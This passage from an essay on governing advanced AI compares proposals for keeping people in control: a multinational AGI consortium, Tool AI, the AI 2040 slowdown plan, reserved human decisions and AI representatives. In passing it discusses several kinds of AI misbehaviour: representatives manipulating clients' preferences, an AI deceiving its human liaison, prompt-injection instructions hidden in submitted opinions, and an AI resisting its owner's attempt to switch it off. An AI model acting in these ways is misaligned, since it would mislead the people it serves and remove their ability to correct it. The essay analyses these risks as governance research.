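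The plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a decision.

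The voting shares might restrain the United States less than they seem to. Votes depend on equity, but companies would get no votes for theirs. Outside investors, including companies, could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity. If companies bought all 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, unless the rules capped its voting share. It would then meet the two-thirds threshold alone and need only the founders' separate approval.

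Technical controls would back up the votes. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. These controls would fail if one country secretly kept a complete copy or seized the data centres before the others reacted.

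Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a precedent for sharing control of AGI. Governments shared a commercially and strategically important technology through Intelsat, an international organisation that set up and owned a global satellite communications system. But no member could have used a communications satellite to disarm the others, so countries would have much stronger reasons to break an AGI agreement.

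The other founders have some bargaining power now. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, could threaten to withhold equipment that chipmakers need. MacAskill thinks such threats might work even if they weren't very credible, since the United States would keep most of the control anyway. But the threats would weaken if the project's AI could replace foreign suppliers. The arrangement is meant to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the United States might see little reason to accept limits on its power.

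The plan's greatest weakness is that it excludes most people. Its nine founding countries have about a tenth of the world's population, and MacAskill calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the rest. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity and a promise that the members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people increases representation by a factor of 100 million, while expanding that coalition to the whole world adds less than a factor of 100. That may be a fair measure of how many moral views the project would take into account, but it doesn't protect the people left out.

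MacAskill defends the plan mainly as an improvement on an American project with no foreign partners. If the realistic alternative were several regulated companies, the coalition might concentrate power more than divide it. He is unsure about the plan, and his doubts include concentration of power and poor decisions by a large bureaucracy.

The founders could also use the AI's rules to protect one another. As MacAskill told Wiblin, countries writing these rules together would each have reason to build AI that refuses to help any leader, including an American president, overthrow democracy at home. They would have less reason to build AI that refuses to help them jointly dominate a country outside the coalition.

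## Limiting what AI is built to do and allowed to decide

Most plans for dividing control over advanced AI assume that somebody will build it. People could instead agree not to build AI that can replace them, or build it and keep some decisions for themselves. For example, a city could refuse to buy a system that runs its whole water network, or buy one and require its water board to choose each year's repairs.

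### Building tools instead

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as AI whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable people. He wants governments to stop anyone from building it.

The combination matters more than any one of these properties. A water authority could use a program that predicts burst mains better than any engineer but can do nothing else, a chatbot that can discuss almost anything but acts only when asked, and a controller that runs the pumps all night but has no other function. The authority would still need people to decide what to do. A system with all three properties could plan the repairs, hire the contractors and deal with whatever went wrong. Aguirre, a physicist, expects many of the dangers to remain even if such systems reliably do what people want, because a handful of companies could take over much of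 society's work.

His alternative is "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks the full combination and people can control it. To enforce the limit, he starts with compute. Developers would report how much they used to train and run each model, and governments would cap both amounts. The training cap would limit how capable a model could become, and the operating cap would limit how fast it could work. Security features in AI chips, like those in phones, would help enforce the caps. Only a few companies make these chips, so inspectors would have few places to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also says inspectors can measure compute, for example by counting operations per second or connected devices.

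A compute cap can't distinguish a tool from an autonomous system, so Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable. They would pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had been careful. If such a system had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a £50 million flood, its developer would face an expected cost of £500,000 a year. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability, giving them a reason to build tools. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could develop them.

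A fixed compute cap gets weaker as methods improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability, after ten years a model under the cap could do what once took 1,024 times as much. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap. A programmer can also turn a chatbot into something like an autonomous agent by connecting it to software that carries out its answers and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy was still a weak point of AI. Companies now use agents for much of their research, so governments would probably have to restrict systems already in use.

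People can lose control even if they use AI only as a tool, as the water board did once it had no engineers to check the AI's draft plans.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, expects superintelligence and wants governments to delay it. Six people wrote its July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* tells a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

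hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, and Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario and introduced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, describe roughly these stages:

1. Around 2029, the United States and China agree to declare their AI chips and temporarily stop training new models.
2. In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
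3. Around 2035, progress stops at AI that matches the best human experts at nearly everything.
4. Huge numbers of these systems, confined to guarded data centres, help people solve alignment.
5. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments hand them some final powers, and the systems go on to develop superintelligence.

Neither country would have to trust the other. Inspectors from both countries would monitor chip factories, which would supply only licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other country could audit. Each government would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator. Companies would publish their algorithms and training methods, but conversations with customers would stay private.

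This openness is also meant to spread power. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that if research is public and nobody can race ahead, other companies and countries will catch up. He compared the rules to ingredient labels on food, because people could see which values a company had trained into its AI. But companies would not publish the weights of frontier models, since criminals or secret projects could use them. Outsiders would know how to make a frontier model but would still need enough licensed compute to train one.

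The countries would also limit economic growth, because a lead in growth could become a military lead. In Alexander's example, the United States grows by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent. If the two economies started at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. Even with the limits, the production of robots and compute could quadruple every year.

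### How much of Plan A people could undo

Compute would keep growing, so if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the agreement. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, so that each country's would be exposed to the other's forces. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the countries would have no procedure for settling a dispute before it reached that point.

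Destroying chips would not return any decisions to people. If the world's compute quadrupled every year for the five years after the deal, 99.9 per cent of it would be new. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Destroying nearly all the new data centres might shut down hospitals and water networks that few people still knew how to run, so a government might not dare.

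*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that people can sound competent when reviewing work long after they have lost the ability to do such work themselves. It concludes that people need to keep practising decision-making when this looks least necessary. The citizens' dividend that Plan A uses to replace wages would not preserve those skills.

Before 2040, people would still decide how high to set the ceiling, which AI designs to ban and how to share the new wealth. AI forecasters would advise them, but they would have little time to decide. Kokotajlo imagines AI that thinks 100 times faster than people, so a week of parliamentary debate would be like nearly two years for it. He expects human thinking to slow social change, but he still expects change to be faster than it is today.

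For the period after 2040, Alexander distinguishes a "sovereignty layer", which aligned AI would control, from a "policy layer", which people would keep. A president would run the country day to day, but if he attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. People would effectively control policy only as long as the AI respected the boundary between the layers, and they might be unable to move that boundary. A comment on the Alignment Forum's *AI 2040*, apparently by one of the plan's authors, goes further, suggesting that by then people should mostly be handing decisions to AI. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, observes that the plan's authors seem careful not to call the handover wise.

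The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does happen. On these estimates, the chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe is about 4 to 17 per cent. Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### What leaders have promised so far

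In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, promised the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but this doesn't commit his company to anything. Evaluators might find a reason to slow down, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to obey them or to stay below any level of capability.

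Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't limit how capable AI can become or reserve any public decision for people.

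Companies can also withdraw their promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has since paused some risky training for several weeks, but it chose when to stop and resume.

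The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways to verify limits on AI. That would be a useful first step towards something like Plan A, but talks about verification wouldn't oblige either country to accept inspectors.

### Decisions reserved for people

Governments can also let companies build capable AI and restrict what it may decide. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" uses, which include some systems in courts and in the supply of water and electricity. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to:

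- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, the Article generally requires two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing and border control.

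The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

Article 14 would give the water board only limited help. The Act covers safety components in water supply, such as systems that monitor pressure, but it may not cover a system that chooses which streets get new mains. Even if it did, the board could override the system's plan but would still need another plan to replace it.

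Moon and Boudreaux propose requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. The minimum would apply in democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure, and would vary with how much legitimacy and reversibility each field needs. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of these coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk.

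The number of seats AI systems could hold in a legislature depends heavily on the limit chosen. Suppose a legislature has 101 seats and passes laws with 51 votes. If every winning coalition had to include at least one person, AI systems could hold up to 50 seats. If people had to make up most of every winning coalition, the limit would be 25. A legislature could also require every law to win a majority of its human members, although the AI members might still be able to block laws that people wanted.

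Military rules reserve some decisions for people more directly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president with only minutes to respond to a warning depends on whoever interprets it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political commitments that later leaders could abandon. They also conflict with the last stage of Plan A, in which an AI could refuse a president's launch order.

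### What the water board would need

Suppose the city passes a bylaw barring crews from replacing a main until the board approves the programme. If the AI system still submits only one programme, three days before the contractors' prices lapse, the board members have no more choice than before.

A better bylaw would require the system to submit its work in January, so that the members have time to consider it. It would also require alternatives, including at least one programme built to the members' instructions. Three members who wanted to start in the east could then ask for a costed eastern plan. The members would also need advice from an engineer who doesn't report to the operations department and has her own readings from the pipes, because otherwise the system could make the eastern plan look unaffordable.

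The members also need to be able to refuse without doing serious damage. Suppose they value the central programme at 10, the eastern one at 12 and a year without any work at 2. If they reject the central programme, they have a chance *q* of getting the eastern one in time. Refusing is worthwhile only if

12*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 10

or *q* > 0.8. Now suppose the authority has a standing contract that would continue last year's repairs, which the members value at 8. The condition becomes 12*q* + 8(1 − *q*) > 10, or *q* > 0.5, so they can afford to refuse on much weaker assurances.

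The fallback limits the system's power even if the members never refuse. If they expect no other offer, they will accept any programme worth more than what they would get by refusing. Without the standing contract, they would accept a poor programme worth 3. With it, the system would have to offer one worth more than 8. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of agenda control in 1978, for voters who could only accept or reject a proposed budget.

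All this costs money, so the city could reserve only a few large decisions for people. It would also need to stop the system from splitting a large programme into hundreds of small repairs that nobody had reserved.

### Objections and replies

A country that limits AI may lose to one that doesn't. Plan A argues that China would accept a slowdown because it is behind and would gain from a tie. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

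Whether the United States would gain from a deal depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In a simple example, winning is worth 100, a shared slowdown is worth 60, and losing the race or losing control of AI is worth nothing. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning and would then have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, racing is worth 63, so it should race. If the chance of losing control is 30 per cent, racing is worth 49, so it should accept the deal. China, with only a 30 per cent chance of winning, would prefer the slowdown in either case. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

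Verification might also fail. Plan A estimates that officials could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance of a secret project reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent. These estimates depend heavily on how much compute such a project would need, which nobody knows. Ordinary consumer chips could also become a problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests limiting or redesigning them if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level.

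Inspectors would find it even harder to verify that people are making the decisions reserved for them, since they can't count real choices the way they count chips. They would need something like the water board's yearly test of asking for a different plan.

Limits also delay benefits. If unrestricted AI would cure a disease in 2032 and restricted AI in 2037, people who might have lived will die in those five years. Aguirre replies that tools can still transform medicine and science. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects output to grow by about 85 per cent in a year by 2032–33 with expert-level AI, even during the slowdown. It also gives a lower guess of 30 to 60 per cent, which would still be far faster than any large economy has ever grown. If AI turns out to be much less useful than that, the limits would delay fewer benefits, but there would also be less reason to have them.

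A pause may end badly if nobody has planned how to end it. Plan A warns that "Plan S", a nearly complete halt to AI progress, could collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race. It cites the arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted about thirty years. The deal that Plan A itself proposes is also fragile. The reply that gave the odds of a secret project put the chance of the deal dissolving or becoming much weaker by 2040 at about 50 per cent. If the deal began in 2029 and the risk was the same every year, it would have only about a 15 per cent chance of lasting thirty years.

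Growth in compute could make a collapse more dangerous. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses a warning from Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, that the extra compute could act like "dry tinder". A shortage of compute might otherwise prevent a sudden jump to superintelligence, and Plan A could remove that protection. The review replies that people would also know more about alignment by then. Plan S would avoid some of this danger but would give people less chance to learn from more capable systems.

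Aguirre wants humanity as a whole, rather than companies by default, to decide whether to lift the limits, and only after it has the scientific understanding and institutions to build more powerful AI safely. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Both plans need someone to judge when the evidence is good enough to proceed, and impatient governments or companies will have strong reasons to say that it is.

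### The five tests

These ratings assume that governments enforce the limits. They are rough judgements, like those for the proposals to divide control.

| Test | Tool AI | Plan A before the handover | Reserved decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives competition | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Resists capture | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Lets people judge | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Allows correction | Strong | Fair | Strong |
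| Includes most people | Fair | Weak | Depends on who decides |

Tool AI does well on judgement and correction because people still do much of the work, so they keep using their skills and employers still need them. It does badly on competition if even one major power builds autonomous systems. Plan A handles competition better as long as the deal lasts, but people would get less and less practice at the work they were supposed to judge. After the handover, correction would depend almost entirely on whether the AI systems were willing to give their powers back.

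Limits on AI need enforcers, who could abuse their position. Under Plan A, two governments would watch each other. This would make secret cheating harder, but it would not stop them from agreeing to exclude everyone else. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who don't really vote. They would get access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following rules largely written by the two governments.

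Reserving decisions for humans is most competitive where speed matters little. A water board can take two months to choose its mains, but a human trader can't approve every trade on a fast electronic market. Reserving a decision also doesn't spread power if one person controls that decision. The city's bylaw would protect its five board members but leave residents in the east with brown water and no vote. The city could let any 2,000 residents put their own costed programme before the board, provided they could get help drawing it up.

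## AI systems that represent people

Residents who wanted to propose their own repair programme to the water board would need maps, cost estimates and somebody to negotiate with contractors. An AI representative (an AI system that acts, negotiates or votes for a particular person or group) could do this work very cheaply. Some researchers think people could stay in charge over the long run by telling AI systems that serve them what they want and leaving the systems to get it. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives", which would find partners, negotiate terms and check that others keep their agreements.

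### One bargain over the mains

Suppose a resident in the east has had brown water for a year. Her AI representative interviews her and estimates that starting this year's work in the east rather than the centre would be worth £120 to her. She reads its summary and adds that she has a new baby, so the crews mustn't drill at night.

The representatives of the city's other 9,999 households do the same. The 3,000 eastern households each value going first at £120, and the 7,000 central households each value it at £40. The centre would easily win a vote, but going first is worth £360,000 in total to the east and only £280,000 to the centre, so the representatives look for a deal. Each eastern household offers £100, which gives each central household about £43. Compared with starting in the centre, each eastern household is £20 better off and each central household about £3 better off.

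The resident gets two days to object before the deal binds her. The board then passes the eastern programme, the crews dig by day, and an escrow account pays the central households once tests show clean water in the east.

The economist Ronald Coase explained why people so rarely make such deals. If bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and a neighbour could agree on a payment that left both better off, without a regulator. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of these costs. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent must either pay to drive past the home of a child with asthma or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name their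 price for a factory's extra emissions.

Large bargains are vulnerable to people who hold out for more. If each of the 7,000 central households could veto the deal, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of demanding a fortune, the chance that none did would be 0.09 per cent. Krier suggests that households join a bargaining club. Each privately states the least it would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. One household gains little by exaggerating, but members who all use the same software might exaggerate together. If the software raised every figure by 30 per cent, the central households would ask for £364,000, more than the east would pay, and the deal would fail.

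### Money, votes and starting rights

The eastern households paid because the centre had the right to go first. If the east had held that right, the centre would have had to offer at least £360,000 for it, and it wouldn't have offered that much. The crews would have started in the east either way, but the eastern households would have been £300,000 richer.

The starting rights can also change where the crews dig. Suppose the eastern households are poor and can pay at most £50 each, or £150,000 in total, so the work starts in the centre. If they had started with the right, they wouldn't have sold it for less than £120 each, and the work would have started in the east. Krier accepts that wealth affects results this way. He calls the choice of starting rights constitutional, and would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

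He would also use equal votes instead of money for some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood. In the water example, votes favour the centre while money favours the east, so whoever chooses the method determines which streets are chosen. This is a form of agenda control that easier bargaining doesn't remove.

Richer people could also have better representatives. Krier expects the cost of a good one to fall to almost nothing, and proposes public vouchers for people who still can't afford one. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but people can lose a lot when the other side has a better negotiator, which isn't true of phones. A reader objected, in a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, that a world of contracts might still favour people with better agents. A voucher for a fixed amount of computing would give little protection against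 an opponent who could spend 1,000 times as much. The stronger side might have to pay for an equally good representative for the weaker one, much as English courts can order a richer spouse to fund the other's lawyers in a divorce.

Some transaction costs are also useful. Another reader of Krier's essay noted that the effort people make can show how much they care, and that AI has made it trivial to send tailored job applications in bulk. If 2,000 residents come to a meeting about brown water, the board learns that they are angry. It would learn much less from 2,000 objections that their AI representatives filed in a second.

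### Running a company nobody can understand

*What Success Might Look Like* describes a hypothetical chief executive, Alice, who directs AI far more capable than she is. Her company maintains a superintelligence, and she can't follow the details of its work. Her assistant Bob, a copy of the system, spends the night turning the company's activity into models and demonstrations. In the morning she questions him for several hours, and they settle on a few decisions for her to make.

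Because Alice doesn't understand the work, the essay proposes describing it by its effects on things she knows about. A shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one. Similarly, Alice doesn't need to understand the equipment in her new data centre, but she needs to know what the company's work will do to people.

Several other safeguards support her. AI systems from another company check Bob's demonstrations, and a human liaison officer, Charlie, questions Bob before she wakes up. Other people review the AI's actions much later, so the AI can't do well just by pleasing its user at the time. An international institution led by people sets the laws that every powerful AI must follow, and people can change those laws.

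The essay acknowledges several limits to this arrangement. An AI that meant to deceive Charlie would succeed, so the system depends on other AIs to catch it. If everyone in Alice's position stopped making an effort, the arrangement would eventually fail, though perhaps not for a long time. Only a few countries have real power, and most people live "far less consequentially" than Alice. If the safeguards work, she has effective authority, but her neighbours may have very little. The essay describes a goal rather than a forecast, so it assumes that many technical and political problems have been solved.

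### Checking someone wiser

The comparison with a kettle works less well for a negotiator because, although the eastern resident can see whether her water is clean, she can't tell that a better representative would have got the same deal for £95.

A large group of clients could find out more than any one of them. Suppose a city randomly assigns one company's representative to 500 households and a rival's to another 500, and the two groups receive average settlements of £60 and £66. If settlements typically vary by about £40 between households, no single household could notice the difference, but luck alone would produce a gap that large between the groups only about one time in fifty. The city could publish such comparisons every year, though they wouldn't reveal a weakness that both companies' systems shared, or harm that nobody had thought to measure.

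It is harder to check whether an AI representative has changed what its client wants. A representative trained to produce satisfied clients could succeed by getting a client clean water or by persuading her that brown water isn't so bad. *What Success Might Look Like* proposes training AI from the start not to influence people in order to make their feedback more predictable. Ordinary advice can also influence people, as Anthropic's experiment with randomly chosen agent preferences showed.

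The city could run a similar test on representatives. Before interviewing each resident, the system would randomly choose whether to ask first about water quality or about the cost of repairs. If one group wanted the eastern mains much more than the other, the order of the questions would have influenced the preferences the interview was supposed to record.

Clients might mislead their representatives as well. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies how people strategically reveal their preferences to an AI that represents them. Suppose a city sets its repair budget at the average of five residents' requests. Four of them want £20 million and the fifth wants £30 million. If she tells her representative that she wants £70 million, the average rises to the £30 million she actually wants. If the city used the middle request instead, exaggerating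 wouldn't help her, because the budget would be £20 million either way.

### AI delegates in experiments

AI representatives could also take part in democratic decisions. Citizens now choose among parties that each offer a bundle of policies, but a representative informed of a citizen's views could vote on each policy separately. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines success as producing the same collective outcome the person would have produced by taking part, which is close to the definition of effective authority. The paper shows that training language models for this role is feasible in groups seeking consensus.

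*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well AI could predict people's policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from a pool of 67. Models learned from half the volunteers, then predicted the choices of the other half from details such as age, education and political views. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and three others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. These were older models that knew little about each person, so a current system that had interviewed someone might do better.

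The predictions also helped to estimate the whole group's views. A random sample of 5 per cent, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity. Adding a model's predicted choices for more people raised this to about 75 per cent.

But the models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. This difference matters more than the average error. Suppose 55 per cent of a city supports a plan, and AI representatives predict everyone's vote with 77 per cent accuracy. They would record 53 per cent support, and the plan would pass. If they were right about 80 per cent of opponents but only 65 per cent of supporters, they would record 45 per cent support, and the plan would fail even though most people support it.

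In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put AI delegates on a public website. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and joins debates while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks all the agents' proposed statements. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

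Agents working from memory tended to write similar opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions in the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer user profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions. The results suggest that the opinions came partly from the models rather than the users, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree will also express similar opinions.

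Users could correct anything their agents had written, and a weekly email invited them to do so, but only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, expects people to trade off the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A correction usually changed the agent's later contributions but not similar ones it had already made elsewhere, so users whose agents joined more debates would have more to fix.

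Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten debates, with two AI judges. Statements written to be specific were the easiest to act on, but the judges disagreed about whether they represented the agents' users. They beat a plain summary in 26 per cent of one judge's clear verdicts and 87 per cent of the other's. Such judges can't yet replace asking people whether a statement represents them.

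Outsiders might also tamper with the process. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British experiment to study attacks in which someone hides instructions to the AI in a written opinion to promote or suppress a view. An AI might obey an instruction such as "ignore the other submissions", which a human chair would dismiss.

### Choosing ends and leaving the means

In most of these proposals, people choose the ends and AI chooses the means. People would have to say what counts as success, decide how much of one good to give up for another, look at the results and change their aims. For example, a resident might tell her AI representative that she would accept a higher bill for clean water, but not if her neighbour had to go without.

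People often find out what they want by doing things, so they may miss this when a representative acts for them. A board member might start the year wanting the lowest cost per litre. Then she visits the east, argues with residents, and realises that she cares about treating districts equally, which she would never have thought to mention in an interview. If her representative had made the visit and sent a summary, she might still be asking for the lowest cost, even though the representative had served her stated aim perfectly.

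Public debate is also supposed to change people's minds, and Low and colleagues ask whether delegated debate can do this when the person isn't there. Their site can't show whether it does, or even whether a user who edits an opinion is correcting her agent or has changed her view. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, argue that democracy needs both participation and delegation. They defend participation because democracy is partly a process of deciding which goals to value, and because people learn from taking part. They also defend delegation, because governments need expertise and people reasonably differ in how much politics they want to do.

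A city could combine the two by choosing 50 residents at random each year to work through one large decision themselves. Before they met, each resident's AI representative would predict how that resident would vote. The residents would vote at the start and again after four days of visits and argument. If the representatives predicted the first votes well but not the second, the city would know roughly how much it was missing by delegating. The process would also give 50 more people practice in making a public decision.

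### Copying the winners

Even perfectly faithful representatives would do people little good if they kept losing to ruthless rivals. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) argues that they wouldn't keep losing, because people with aligned AI can copy whatever their rivals do to gain influence. This is the most optimistic argument for that conclusion, and the one Carlsmith questioned.

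Suppose hostile AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with AI that serves them control the rest. The people can be treated as 99 groups with 1 per cent each. If all 100 parties can use the same strategies and are competing for shares of a fixed total, none has an advantage, so each can expect to end up with 1 per cent, and the people together with 99 per cent. They don't need to know yet how they will use it, because money, knowledge and security are useful for almost any purpose. An owner could tell her AI to make money and keep it under her control, then decide later how to spend it.

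A future in which AI systems represent people may not be peaceful or equal. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he imagines economic competition continuing in a typical good future. He was thinking of outcomes people could realistically achieve, and warned that anyone who describes the distant future concretely will say some silly things.

The argument also implies that people's shares stay as they are, so someone who starts with almost nothing will still have almost nothing in the end, however well her AI copies the winners.

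Other people's strategies may also be hard to copy. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* observes that AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and that simple goals are easier to coordinate around. A company can readily train AI to increase profit, but a city would struggle to train AI to make the city a good place to grow up. People also have to stay alive to work out what they value, while an AI with a fixed goal can pursue it without keeping anyone alive.

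In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an obedient AI, which respects its owner's mistakes, will lose ground to one that doesn't have to. Christiano replied that the AI should serve what its owner would want on reflection, including her wish to stay in control. Dai then asked what happens if she tries to switch the AI off and it concludes that on reflection she would want it to keep running. An AI representative comes closer to governing its owner as it relies more on its own judgement of her wishes.

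The argument also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true when both could be destroyed. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, also by Dai, shows this with a game. Player A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2, and the destruction of both at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise destroys both. If A waits, B has the same three options. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

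B would attack, since 60 per cent is better than 50. So for A, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders, even though the two players are equally strong and have the same moves. A can't copy B's advantage, which is that B doesn't care what happens if it loses.

Scruples can create a similar disadvantage. In notes on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete, Schaeffer distinguishes the extra resources needed to build aligned AI from the disadvantages of the values themselves, which may rule out certain acts. Better technology might remove the need for extra resources, but not the disadvantages of the values. For example, a city that would never poison a reservoir can't credibly threaten to do so, so it would need defences and allies that made such threats against it useless. Its representatives could help arrange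 these, but only before somebody made the threat.

### How the versions compare

These ratings assume that the representatives are competent and mostly loyal.

| Test | Bargaining | Democratic delegates | Alice's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives competition | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Resists capture | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Lets people judge | Fair | Weak | Fair |
| Allows correction | Fair | Fair | Fair |
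| Includes most people | Depends on wealth | Strong | Weak |

AI representatives can act as fast as rival AI systems, so people can compete without giving up their say in decisions. Alice's company also depends on an international institution that punishes firms for excluding people from decisions.

All of these systems are vulnerable to capture by their suppliers. A company that supplied the representatives of 6,000 of the city's 10,000 households could win any vote, though the count would still show 6,000 separate voters. Krier expects clients to abandon disloyal agents because switching will be nearly free, but clients first have to notice the disloyalty, and a resident whose supplier holds ten years of interviews with her may not want to start again. The law could let residents take their records to a new supplier, cap each supplier's share of the vote, and give the public a say in how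 suppliers train their models, along the lines of *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*.

A representative also can't enforce a deal against whoever controls the courts and the police. Krier acknowledges the problem, analysed by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that rulers can't credibly promise not to use their power later. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make rulers lose more by breaking their word. That might work as long as the rulers still needed something from the public. The eastern households got their mains because they had £300,000 to offer. If nobody needs a resident's work, even the best negotiator can bargain only with her vote, her legal rights and what she owns.

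## Keeping influence through ownership and income

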